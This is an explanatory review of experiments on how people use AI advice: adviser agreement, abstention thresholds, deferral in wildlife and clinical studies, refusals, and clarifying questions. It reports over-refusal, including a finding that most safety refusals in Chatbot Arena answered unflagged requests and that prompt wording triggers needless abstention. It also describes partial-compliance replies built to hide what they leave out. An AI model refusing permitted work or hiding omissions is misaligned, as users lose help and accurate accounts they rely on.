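| Wrong | Two right, one wrong | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right | All wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Right | Two wrong, one right | 11 of 16 (69%) |

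A dissenting passage made people about 25 points less likely to switch whether the majority was right or wrong, as a randomly placed hedge would. The groups were small, and everyone answered the same question.

Contradictions can also appear within a single answer. In an experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that couldn't all be true. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, these contradictions made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. Hedging wrong answers had a similar effect.

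### Agreement between answers

People also treat agreement among advisers as a sign that an answer is right. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. The advisers were simple prediction models, not chatbots, although GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

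In two of the three tasks, people made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one. In the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three. Five advisers were no better than one in any task, and advice split three to two did not improve on people's own first answers.

Unanimous advice was very persuasive. In the income task with three advisers, people who first disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 90% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When one adviser dissented, they switched to the majority's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. Giving unanimous advice more weight can be sensible, since panels of five were highly accurate when unanimous, but people still gave up most of their right answers when a unanimous panel was wrong.

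*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested how people respond to seeing whether an AI's two assessments agree. The AI judged used-car prices from photos and from written specifications, then combined the two assessments into advice. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. People followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

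Repeated answers from one chatbot are even less independent than answers from separate advisers. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question and found no significant effect on trust. In interviews, some said similar answers made the model seem reliable, and one took differing answers as a sign that it knew a lot. But in one set of ten answers to a logic puzzle, eight opened by naming the same wrong person, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

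## Systems that answer some questions and withhold the rest

When a system is unsure, it can withhold its answer instead of listing several candidates. The answers it does give are then strictly scoped. Most experiments on this compare a system that sometimes abstains with one that always answers. Two experiments come closer to comparing withheld answers with graded ones, but neither involved a chatbot.

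### The abstention threshold

The system usually estimates the chance that its answer is right, answers if the estimate is above a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions and estimates its chances accurately. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the last 10.

| Threshold | Answers given | Share of those that are right | Answers withheld | Withheld answers that were right |
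|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 90 | 82% | 10 | 3 |
| 70% | 70 | 89% | 30 | 15 |
| 90% | 40 | 95% | 60 | 39 |

Raising the threshold removes errors, but each step withholds more right answers for every error removed. The first step, to 50%, withholds seven wrong answers and three right ones. The last step, from 70% to 90%, withholds six wrong answers and 24 right ones.

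The best threshold depends partly on how bad an error is. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, and silence does neither, answering pays when

chance of being right > k / (k + 1)

If errors are four times as bad as right answers are good, the threshold should be 80%.

The best threshold also depends on what users do with the unanswered questions. Suppose they accept every answer they get and work out the rest themselves. Someone who gets half of the unanswered questions right ends up with 77 right answers if the chatbot has no threshold, 79 if the threshold is 50%, and 68 if it is 90%. Someone who can ask a pharmacist, and so gets 90% of them right, does best with the 90% threshold, ending up with 92 right answers, compared with 77 without a threshold. The best threshold here equals the user's own accuracy, so no fixed threshold is best for both people.

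This calculation assumes that users do as well on the withheld questions as on any others, but questions that are hard for models are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a model that sorts photos from motion-triggered wildlife cameras by whether they contain an animal. When the model's score fell in an uncertain middle range, the system deferred, passing the photo to a person. People who judged a sample of these photos without seeing the model's prediction were right on 66% of those the model had classified correctly, but on only 51% of those it had got wrong, about the rate expected from guessing.

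Bondi and colleagues estimate that the system would still cut the number of photos people have to review from 109,000 a month to about 1,000. It deferred on 1,297 of about 150,000 test photos. The model was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred, even though it deferred so few.

### How well chatbots choose when to abstain

A threshold works only as well as the estimates behind it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested leading language models of the time on questions they should not have answered definitively, such as ambiguous ones. The models did well when the answer was unknown but struggled in every other situation. Longer reasoning improved their results on reasoning tasks but generally made them worse at abstaining. Newer models may do better.

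Models can also abstain too much. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. Without that option, the models answered most of the same questions correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. Still, the result shows that the wording of a question can change whether a chatbot answers it.

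### Assistants limited to one domain

Some assistants answer only from a fixed collection of documents, such as a government department's guidance. The collection limits which answers the assistant can support, but the assistant still has to detect when the documents don't contain the answer.

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested question-answering systems on 245 Korean regional policy reports, using 100 questions, ten of which the reports could not answer. The paper's own system, also called MARO, uses several language-model agents to plan a search, draft an answer and check it. On the unanswerable questions it tended to hedge, admitting that evidence was missing but still offering related or speculative information. A simpler system, which retrieved passages and wrote an answer from them, refused the unanswerable questions but also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones.

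The simpler system refused about a fifth of the 90 answerable questions, or about 18. If it also refused all ten unanswerable ones, nearly two-thirds of its refusals were on questions the reports could answer. A user who took a refusal to mean "the reports don't cover this" would then usually have been wrong. MARO's users would instead have to separate supported answers from speculation.

Khoeurn and colleagues measured the systems' answers but not what users did with them. There seems to be no published experiment on how limiting a government chatbot or similar assistant to one domain affects people's decisions.

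### How silence affects later advice

When a system withholds an answer, it may also change how people treat the answers it gives later. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 online participants (after exclusions), who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. They compared giving unqualified advice on every decision with giving it on only some.

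Each decision had four or five options, two of them equally good and the rest clearly worse. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's message, and never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The experiment had three stages:

- On the first two decisions, everyone got advice.
- On two of the next four, chosen at random, one group saw only "No advice available." The control group instead saw a recommendation to pick one of the good options, even if they had already picked the other.
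- On the last two, everyone again got advice. It always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

Wolczynski and colleagues measured acceptance as the share of cases in the last two decisions in which people switched to the recommended option. They separately analysed the 115 people who had rated their own financial skills highest. They call this group experts, although its members were not professionals.

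| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others: accepted later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Experts: mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others: mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention had a significantly more positive effect on experts than on non-experts. The fall of about 5 points among non-experts was not statistically significant, so the evidence that abstention discourages less confident people from taking later advice is weak. The changes in the two groups nearly cancel out because there were three times as many non-experts as experts. A company that tested such a system on all its users together might conclude that abstention made no difference.

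The effect of abstention seems to have depended on how skilled people thought they were. When Wolczynski and colleagues used the accuracy of participants' first choices instead of their self-ratings, they found no sign that the effect depended on accuracy.

### Whether silence reduces mental effort

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of weighing advice. Someone confident in their own judgement has to decide each time whether to defer to the AI, but not when it abstains. Experts did report about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others reported no change.

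But lower burden accounted for only a small part of the rise in acceptance. In the statistical model, it raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 6.2), out of a total difference of about 15 points. Wolczynski and colleagues also report that abstention had almost no remaining effect once they allowed for burden. But that figure averages experts and non-experts, whose changes went in opposite directions, so it would have been close to zero anyway. Participants also rated their burden after making their decisions, so we can't tell whether lower burden made them more willing to accept advice or the other way round.

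A before-and-after comparison is clearer. It covers 182 cases in which an expert's first choice was wrong, and the dividing point in each case is the first silence or, in the control group, the recommendation that replaced it.

| Experts' acceptance of advice when their first choice was wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI sometimes abstained | 60.6% | 67.2% |
| AI always advised | 56.7% | 41.4% |

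The two groups began at similar levels of acceptance, which suggests that the instructions alone didn't cause the later difference. Acceptance then held steady in one group and fell in the control group, though the fall was only marginally significant. The system's silence therefore seems to have kept experts from losing interest in the advice, rather than increasing their initial interest.

One possible reason for that fall is that the control group got extra recommendations to change choices that were already good, which could have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject. Wolczynski and colleagues checked this and found that experts in the control group whom the AI had disagreed with more often were no less likely to accept its advice at the end. They also found no sign that withholding advice had made experts more confident in the AI or less confident in themselves.

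### What the accuracy result leaves out

In an exploratory analysis, abstention also had a more positive effect on final accuracy for experts than for non-experts. Experts' acceptance rose more when their first choice had been wrong than when it had been right, but neither rise was statistically significant by the usual standard.

This doesn't show that experts became better at telling good advice from bad, because all the advice was good. Anyone who accepted more of it when their first choice was wrong would become more accurate. If some of the advice had been wrong, accepting it as readily could have caused more errors. The accuracy figures also leave out any mistakes participants made on the two earlier decisions where the AI gave no advice.

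The AI withheld recommendations at random, so its silences carried no information about the quality of its advice or the difficulty of the decision. But participants had read that the AI gave recommendations when its input was "judged to be beneficial". Wolczynski and colleagues had refined these instructions with 360 other people until they were clear and credible. The team made the silences random to separate the experience of a selective adviser from the benefits of better advice, which a real system might also provide.

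The instructions gave participants a flattering explanation for the chatbot's silence. A chatbot that said "I don't know enough to advise you" might lose credibility, and one that gave no reason might seem broken. A fifteen-minute session also can't show whether experts would stay receptive over months of use.

### What people infer when a system defers

Bondi and colleagues studied how withholding an answer affects people's own answers to the same question. They showed 198 people 80 photos on which the wildlife model had deferred, and asked whether each contained an animal. Each photo came with a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both, or neither. Participants knew that the AI sometimes deferred, but not that it had deferred on all 80 photos. The table shows how often they were right. The figures for photos with a prediction are calculated from averages that Bondi and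 colleagues report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder. They didn't record how long people took, so this remains a guess.

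The second row is close to a direct comparison of withholding and hedging. The message "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" gives an answer and signals doubt about it, without giving the probability that it is right. Accuracy was about 3 points lower with this message than with the notice alone.

Among photos without the notice, seeing a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Correct predictions seem to have helped less because people already tended to agree with the model on the photos it got right. On these figures, showing a prediction improves accuracy only if its chance of being correct is above 63% (8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7)), a break-even point like the one for hedges.

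The predictions in the experiment were right half the time because Bondi and colleagues had balanced the photos. Across all the deferred photos, the model was right 57.7% of the time, which is still below 63%. Showing those predictions would have lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. A system with a higher threshold would withhold many predictions that are more than 63% accurate, and showing those with a warning might well be better than hiding them.

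Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the deferral notice, but the effects of the messages combined slightly differently for them.

### Silence about part of an answer

Each photo had one question, and the system either answered it or didn't. A chatbot's reply to a medical question often has several parts, and the chatbot may be able to support only some of them.

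In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or a combination of these. They judged how likely each condition was and chose treatments.

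All participants began with three cases without AI. On the next six, one group saw an AI's score for each condition, from 0 ("unlikely") to 100 ("likely"). The other group saw similar scores, but for some conditions the message "the model defers to you" replaced the score. The study therefore compares graded answers with withheld ones. The table covers only the conditions where the system deferred or, in the first group, would have deferred.

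| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra unnecessary treatment that the scores had caused. But clinicians who were not shown the scores missed as many needed treatments as those who were, and significantly more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one in respiratory failure. Overall accuracy was 5 points higher with the scores withheld than with them shown, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference.

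Clinicians who saw deferrals first had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken a deferral to mean the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure, a clinician may treat the pneumonia and think less about heart failure.

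Experience with AI or similar tools may help. Among clinicians who had used such tools at work, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher when the system deferred than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other clinicians. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to properly test the difference between the groups' results.

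The experiment's design favoured withholding, because Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. About 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own estimates, so it would probably withhold many more correct scores. The scores also expressed likelihood but were unreliable on these conditions, so the results don't show how withholding compares with a well-calibrated graded answer.

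Strictly scoped answers often cover only part of a question. If a chatbot names two drugs that interact with ibuprofen and leaves out a third because the evidence for it is weak, a user may conclude that the third is safe. The clinicians saw an explicit notice for every missing score and still missed more treatments, so lay users who get no such notice could do worse.

### Leaving a question unanswered

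When an AI withholds an answer, users can also leave the question open, which is sometimes the best choice. They seem less likely to do this when an AI always answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were allowed to decline difficult questions did so much less often when they could ask an AI for an answer. The same happened in a version with 310 people in which all the AI's answers were wrong. In a further study of 812 people, AI advice nearly doubled participants' confidence in their answers.

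These studies compare having an AI adviser with not having one. They didn't test whether a chatbot that sometimes abstains leaves people more willing to admit that they don't know, though that would be a reasonable expectation.

### Refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge

*Cannot or Should Not?* argues that existing classifications of refusals often cover only cases where a system should not answer, not those where it cannot. Much of the research on how people feel about refusals also concerns safety, so it may exaggerate how much they would dislike a system that declines to answer because it doesn't know.

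*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two language models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the replies in nearly 50,000 of these contests. It distinguished "technical" replies, which cited a lack of information or ability, from "disclaimers", which cited a limitation but still attempted an answer.

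| Reply | Won | Lost | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 13% |
| Refusal for ethical or safety reasons | 8% | 51% | 4% |

People disliked both technical refusals and refusals for safety, but safety refusals did about twice as badly. Pasch suggests that users can feel judged by a safety refusal, while a technical refusal only tells them that the system has a limit. Many safety refusals may also have seemed unnecessary, since 70% of them were responses to requests that an automated safety check did not flag as harmful.

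Among the technical replies, hedging did better than withholding. After Pasch allowed for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies, a disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 10 points and a technical refusal by about 21. However, the two kinds of reply may have come from different sorts of question, and a hedged guess is more useful for some questions, such as a football team's line-up, than for others, such as today's gold price.

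Users' preferences are also a poor measure of how well a reply served them. One of Pasch's examples of a technical refusal is a model that says it has no access to the current gold price. If the competing model had invented a price, a user might well have preferred that reply. The data don't record which replies were correct, so they can't show whether users were better off with the ones they chose.

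No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of chatbot users given hedged answers to doubtful questions with those of users given no answer to the same questions. The wildlife and hospital experiments come closest. In both, withholding the doubtful answer led to somewhat higher accuracy than showing it, but the answers shown were right half the time at best.

### Explanations and partial answers

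How a system declines also affects how people feel about it. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on technical limitations and one on restrictions from social policy. People found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating, least useful and least appropriate. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. In Pasch's data, technical refusals also did slightly better when they engaged with the subject of the question, but not when they were longer.

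*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared full answers with four kinds of safety refusal. The 480 American participants imagined harmless or harmful reasons for making requests and rated prepared replies, giving 3,840 ratings in all. They rated every kind of refusal below a full answer, whatever their imagined reason for asking. Flat refusals did worst, and refusals with an explanation or an offer of related information did somewhat better. "Partial compliance" did best of the four, lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal.

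Partial compliance, like a strictly scoped answer, gives some information and withholds the rest. But Zheng and colleagues designed these replies to be vague and seem cooperative, without saying that anything was missing. People may have liked them partly because they didn't notice the omission. That may do little harm when the missing part is dangerous instructions, but it could do a lot when it is a drug interaction. Zheng and colleagues measured only how people felt about the replies, not how many would have gone on to look for what was left out.

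## Questions narrowed before they are answered

When a question has more than one meaning, a chatbot may be uncertain what to answer even if it has good information on the subject. It can then narrow the question by choosing one meaning or by asking the user which one they meant.

Most of the experiments below compare systems that ask questions first with systems that answer straight away, and none compares asking with giving a graded answer.

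People often write ambiguous questions because they leave out what seems obvious to them, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out. Su and Cardie (2026) give the example "Who played Annie?" in *Knowing but Not Showing*. There were versions in 1982, 1999 and 2014, and someone who has just seen one of them might not give the year. Other questions leave out a date ("Who was the president?") or a country, or use a name that several people share.

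### Four replies to "Who played Annie?"

| Response | Reply | What the user has to do | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | Quvenzhané Wallis. | Realise that there are other versions | That the answer is about the wrong film |
| Name the meaning assumed | In the 2014 film, Quvenzhané Wallis. | Notice the year and compare it with the film they meant | Any other assumption the reply leaves unstated |
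| Answer for each meaning | Aileen Quinn in 1982, Alicia Morton in 1999 and Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014. | Read all three and pick one | A meaning missing from the list |
| Ask a clarifying question | Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film? | Know the year, and reply | A meaning missing from the options |

If an assistant guesses what a question means without saying so, the user gets an unqualified answer, and checking it may not expose a wrong guess. A user who meant the 1982 film *Annie* and searches for "Quvenzhané Wallis Annie" will find plenty of pages confirming that she played Annie.

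When a question has more than one meaning, a chatbot can guess which one the user intended and state that meaning in its reply, which makes the answer strictly scoped. It can also answer for each meaning. Unlike the entries in a list of candidate answers, these answers are all right, and only the user knows which one they need. A clarifying question postpones the answer, as an abstention does, but the user learns from it what information the chatbot needs.

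The last two replies, the list and the question, both suggest that there are only three possibilities. *Annie* was a stage musical before it was a film, so a user who saw it on stage needs none of these names, but may pick the closest one if they believe there are no others. None of the four replies prevents ordinary errors either, since a chatbot can choose the right film and still name the wrong actress.

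In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), people mostly preferred answering a clarifying question to seeing the answers to every meaning of an ambiguous question. Three people judged each ambiguous question, and all three preferred seeing every answer only when the question had at most three meanings, probably because longer lists take more reading.

The approach users prefer does not always give the better result. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that a model trained to answer for each meaning did better than one that asked a clarifying question first. Some of the clarifying questions addressed the wrong ambiguity, such as which country's release of *Annie* the user saw. The test used simulated users, and the simulation caused some of the failures.

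### How often chatbots ask

Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

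Newer systems also tend to answer without first narrowing the question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, on requests with key information missing. Most often the agents didn't mention the gap. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, which did not reliably lead to better answers.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions more often creates other problems. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous general knowledge questions with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. The user answered relevant questions and corrected wrong assumptions. The table compares no special instructions, an instruction to ask whenever a question was ambiguous, and instructions refined by reviewing mistakes in earlier conversations.

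| Instructions | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Turns | Conversations free of wrong assumptions and needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ask if ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Refined | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 39% |

The model's final accuracy was between 60% and 65% in all three cases. But this test understates the harm of silent guesses, because the simulated user noticed and corrected every wrong assumption, while a real user may accept the answer and leave.

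### When the AI isn't sure what the user is referring to

The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues concerns referential uncertainty, in which the AI doesn't know which object a person means. The human player sees a pattern of four pieces but not the pieces available, while the AI sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern. If the player asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI has to guess or ask.

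Poelitz and colleagues replayed moments from recorded games to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and asked the models how likely each piece was to be the intended one. As instructions went from very precise to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose too. Adding pieces that looked like the right one raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed stated uncertainty. The models tended to settle on one of the look-alikes instead of dividing their confidence among them. A model may therefore report uncertainty when a request is vague but not when a detailed request fits two things.

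When given the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well placed. It asked on 22% of turns where the AI in the recorded game had picked the wrong piece, and on 11% of turns where that AI had picked the right one.

The human part of the study shows how people respond when an AI states the meaning it has assumed. The AI's original messages often just repeated the player's vague words. When it precisely described the piece it had picked, people accepted far fewer wrong moves, though still more than half of them. The description hardly changed how confident people thought the AI sounded. Another group saw the AI's board instead of a description, and accepted 30% of wrong moves and 65% of right ones.

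No group in the human study saw the AI ask a clarifying question, so the results don't show whether asking would have worked better than describing the piece.

### What good and poor questions do

Clarifying questions can help people give details they wouldn't have thought to mention. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) tested this with 130 people who had their own health questions. Each person used both an ordinary chatbot, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a version trained to ask for context. The trained version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one.

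People found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two versions directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would use in future. Conversations about the cause of symptoms were longer with the version that asked questions, at 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. The two versions had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the difference in ratings, and the study didn't measure whether the answers were right.

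Users may not notice a chatbot's questions when they come inside or after long answers. In an earlier round of interviews where the questions were placed this way, only one of ten people answered any of them directly, and one participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues later put the questions in a separate column from the answer. In another round, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer, so waiting for an answer doesn't seem to put people off.

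Users' answers to clarifying questions can be wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product willingly answered 11 to 21 questions on average, but 12–17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. A system that treats every answer as certain could rule out the right product.

Poor clarifying questions can be worse than none. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved people's web searches and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. *Asking Clarifying Questions*, a later experiment by Zou, Sun and colleagues, studied the effects over a whole search, with 89 participants looking for information on topics such as the city of Bellevue in Washington. One good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with several options, while a poor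 one asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

| Questions shown | Correct results found | Time spent searching | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 67 seconds | 3.33 |
| Only good ones | 3.0 | 90 seconds | 3.65 |
| Only poor ones | 2.2 | 69 seconds | 3.00 |
| One with every search, including good ones | 2.5 | 109 seconds | 3.32 |

People who saw only good questions found about 2.0 correct results a minute, compared with 1.7 for those who saw none and 1.4 for those who saw a question with every search. However, no group differed statistically significantly from the group without questions in results or time. Poor questions lowered satisfaction but did not visibly harm the search itself, so the evidence of harm to performance comes mainly from the 2023 study.

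Data from a real search engine also suggest that clarifying questions help. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used the clarifying questions than across the search engine as a whole. But people chose whether to use the questions, so those sessions may have differed in other ways.

### Accepting more after answering questions

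These studies mostly measure whether people like the questions and find what they want. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answering questions also makes people less careful with the chatbot's answer. The 180 participants each considered three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response, and the other half got the response straight away.

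Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For a smart lock, for example, one requirement was installation within a week, and the accompanying preference was whether to fit the lock oneself or pay someone. The two clarifying questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts, and the response followed the participant's choices. Where the chatbot hadn't asked, the response used one of the two options, chosen at random.

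Each person saw three responses. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one, for instance by recommending self-installation with a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. In the group that answered questions, one fault was in a part the questions had touched on and the other was in the part they hadn't. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find every fault without looking anything up.

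| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| – fault in a part the questions touched | – | 60% |
| – fault elsewhere | – | 43% |
| Described the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Time spent reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

The differences between the two groups in the table were statistically significant, except for the drop in how often people described the fault. People who answered questions also opened the chatbot's sources less often (for 37% of responses, compared with 46%), but this difference wasn't significant.

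Acceptance rose by similar amounts for sound and faulty responses, so people were about as good at telling them apart as before. Accepting more of both is worthwhile only if the chatbot is right often enough. Suppose accepting a faulty response does four times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. The extra acceptance then has a net benefit only if more than about 78% of responses are sound (4 × 13 / (4 × 13 + 15)). In the experiment, a third of responses were sound. In ordinary use, good questions should also prevent some faulty responses by clearing up misunderstandings. The experiment left out this benefit by giving both groups the same number of faults.

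Acceptance also rose partly because the responses better fit what people wanted. People who had answered questions asked for changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for those who had not. Some people in the second group may have rejected a faulty response because they disliked an option, without noticing the fault.

People who answered the chatbot's questions described the fault in 37% of cases when it was in the part the chatbot hadn't asked about, almost the same as people who got no questions. They described it in only 23% of cases when it was in a part the questions had touched. Better fit alone doesn't easily explain this difference. They seem to have checked less carefully where they had just told the chatbot what they wanted.

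### Feeling understood and getting a personalised answer

Zheng and colleagues explain this partly through "grounding", people's use of questions and replies to establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. Once the chatbot has asked about the installation and followed the user's reply, the matter can feel settled, even though the user has only decided who will fit the lock and still doesn't know whether the parts will arrive in time.

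The ratings fit this explanation. People who answered questions felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and saw less need to double-check its responses (5.1 versus 5.7). They relied on the assistant more, although general trust in it didn't differ detectably between the groups.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of personalising the answer. The parts the chatbot asked about always matched the participant's choice, while the remaining part matched it only by chance. People may have skimmed a paragraph because it gave them what they wanted, whether or not a question came first. Zheng and colleagues think both effects probably contributed. They add that people had already thought about the options when answering the questions, which could have made the response quicker to read.

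A further experiment could separate the two by asking some participants questions and then ignoring their replies, and by giving others a response that matched their preferences without asking. Testing decisions with real consequences and other kinds of error would also help. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources, so Zheng and colleagues left factual errors out of the main experiment.

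They suggest that chatbots run extra checks on the parts of an answer that their clarifying questions addressed, since users are least likely to find faults there. A chatbot could also show which requirements it has checked. Simply marking a topic as "covered" might give users another reason not to check it.
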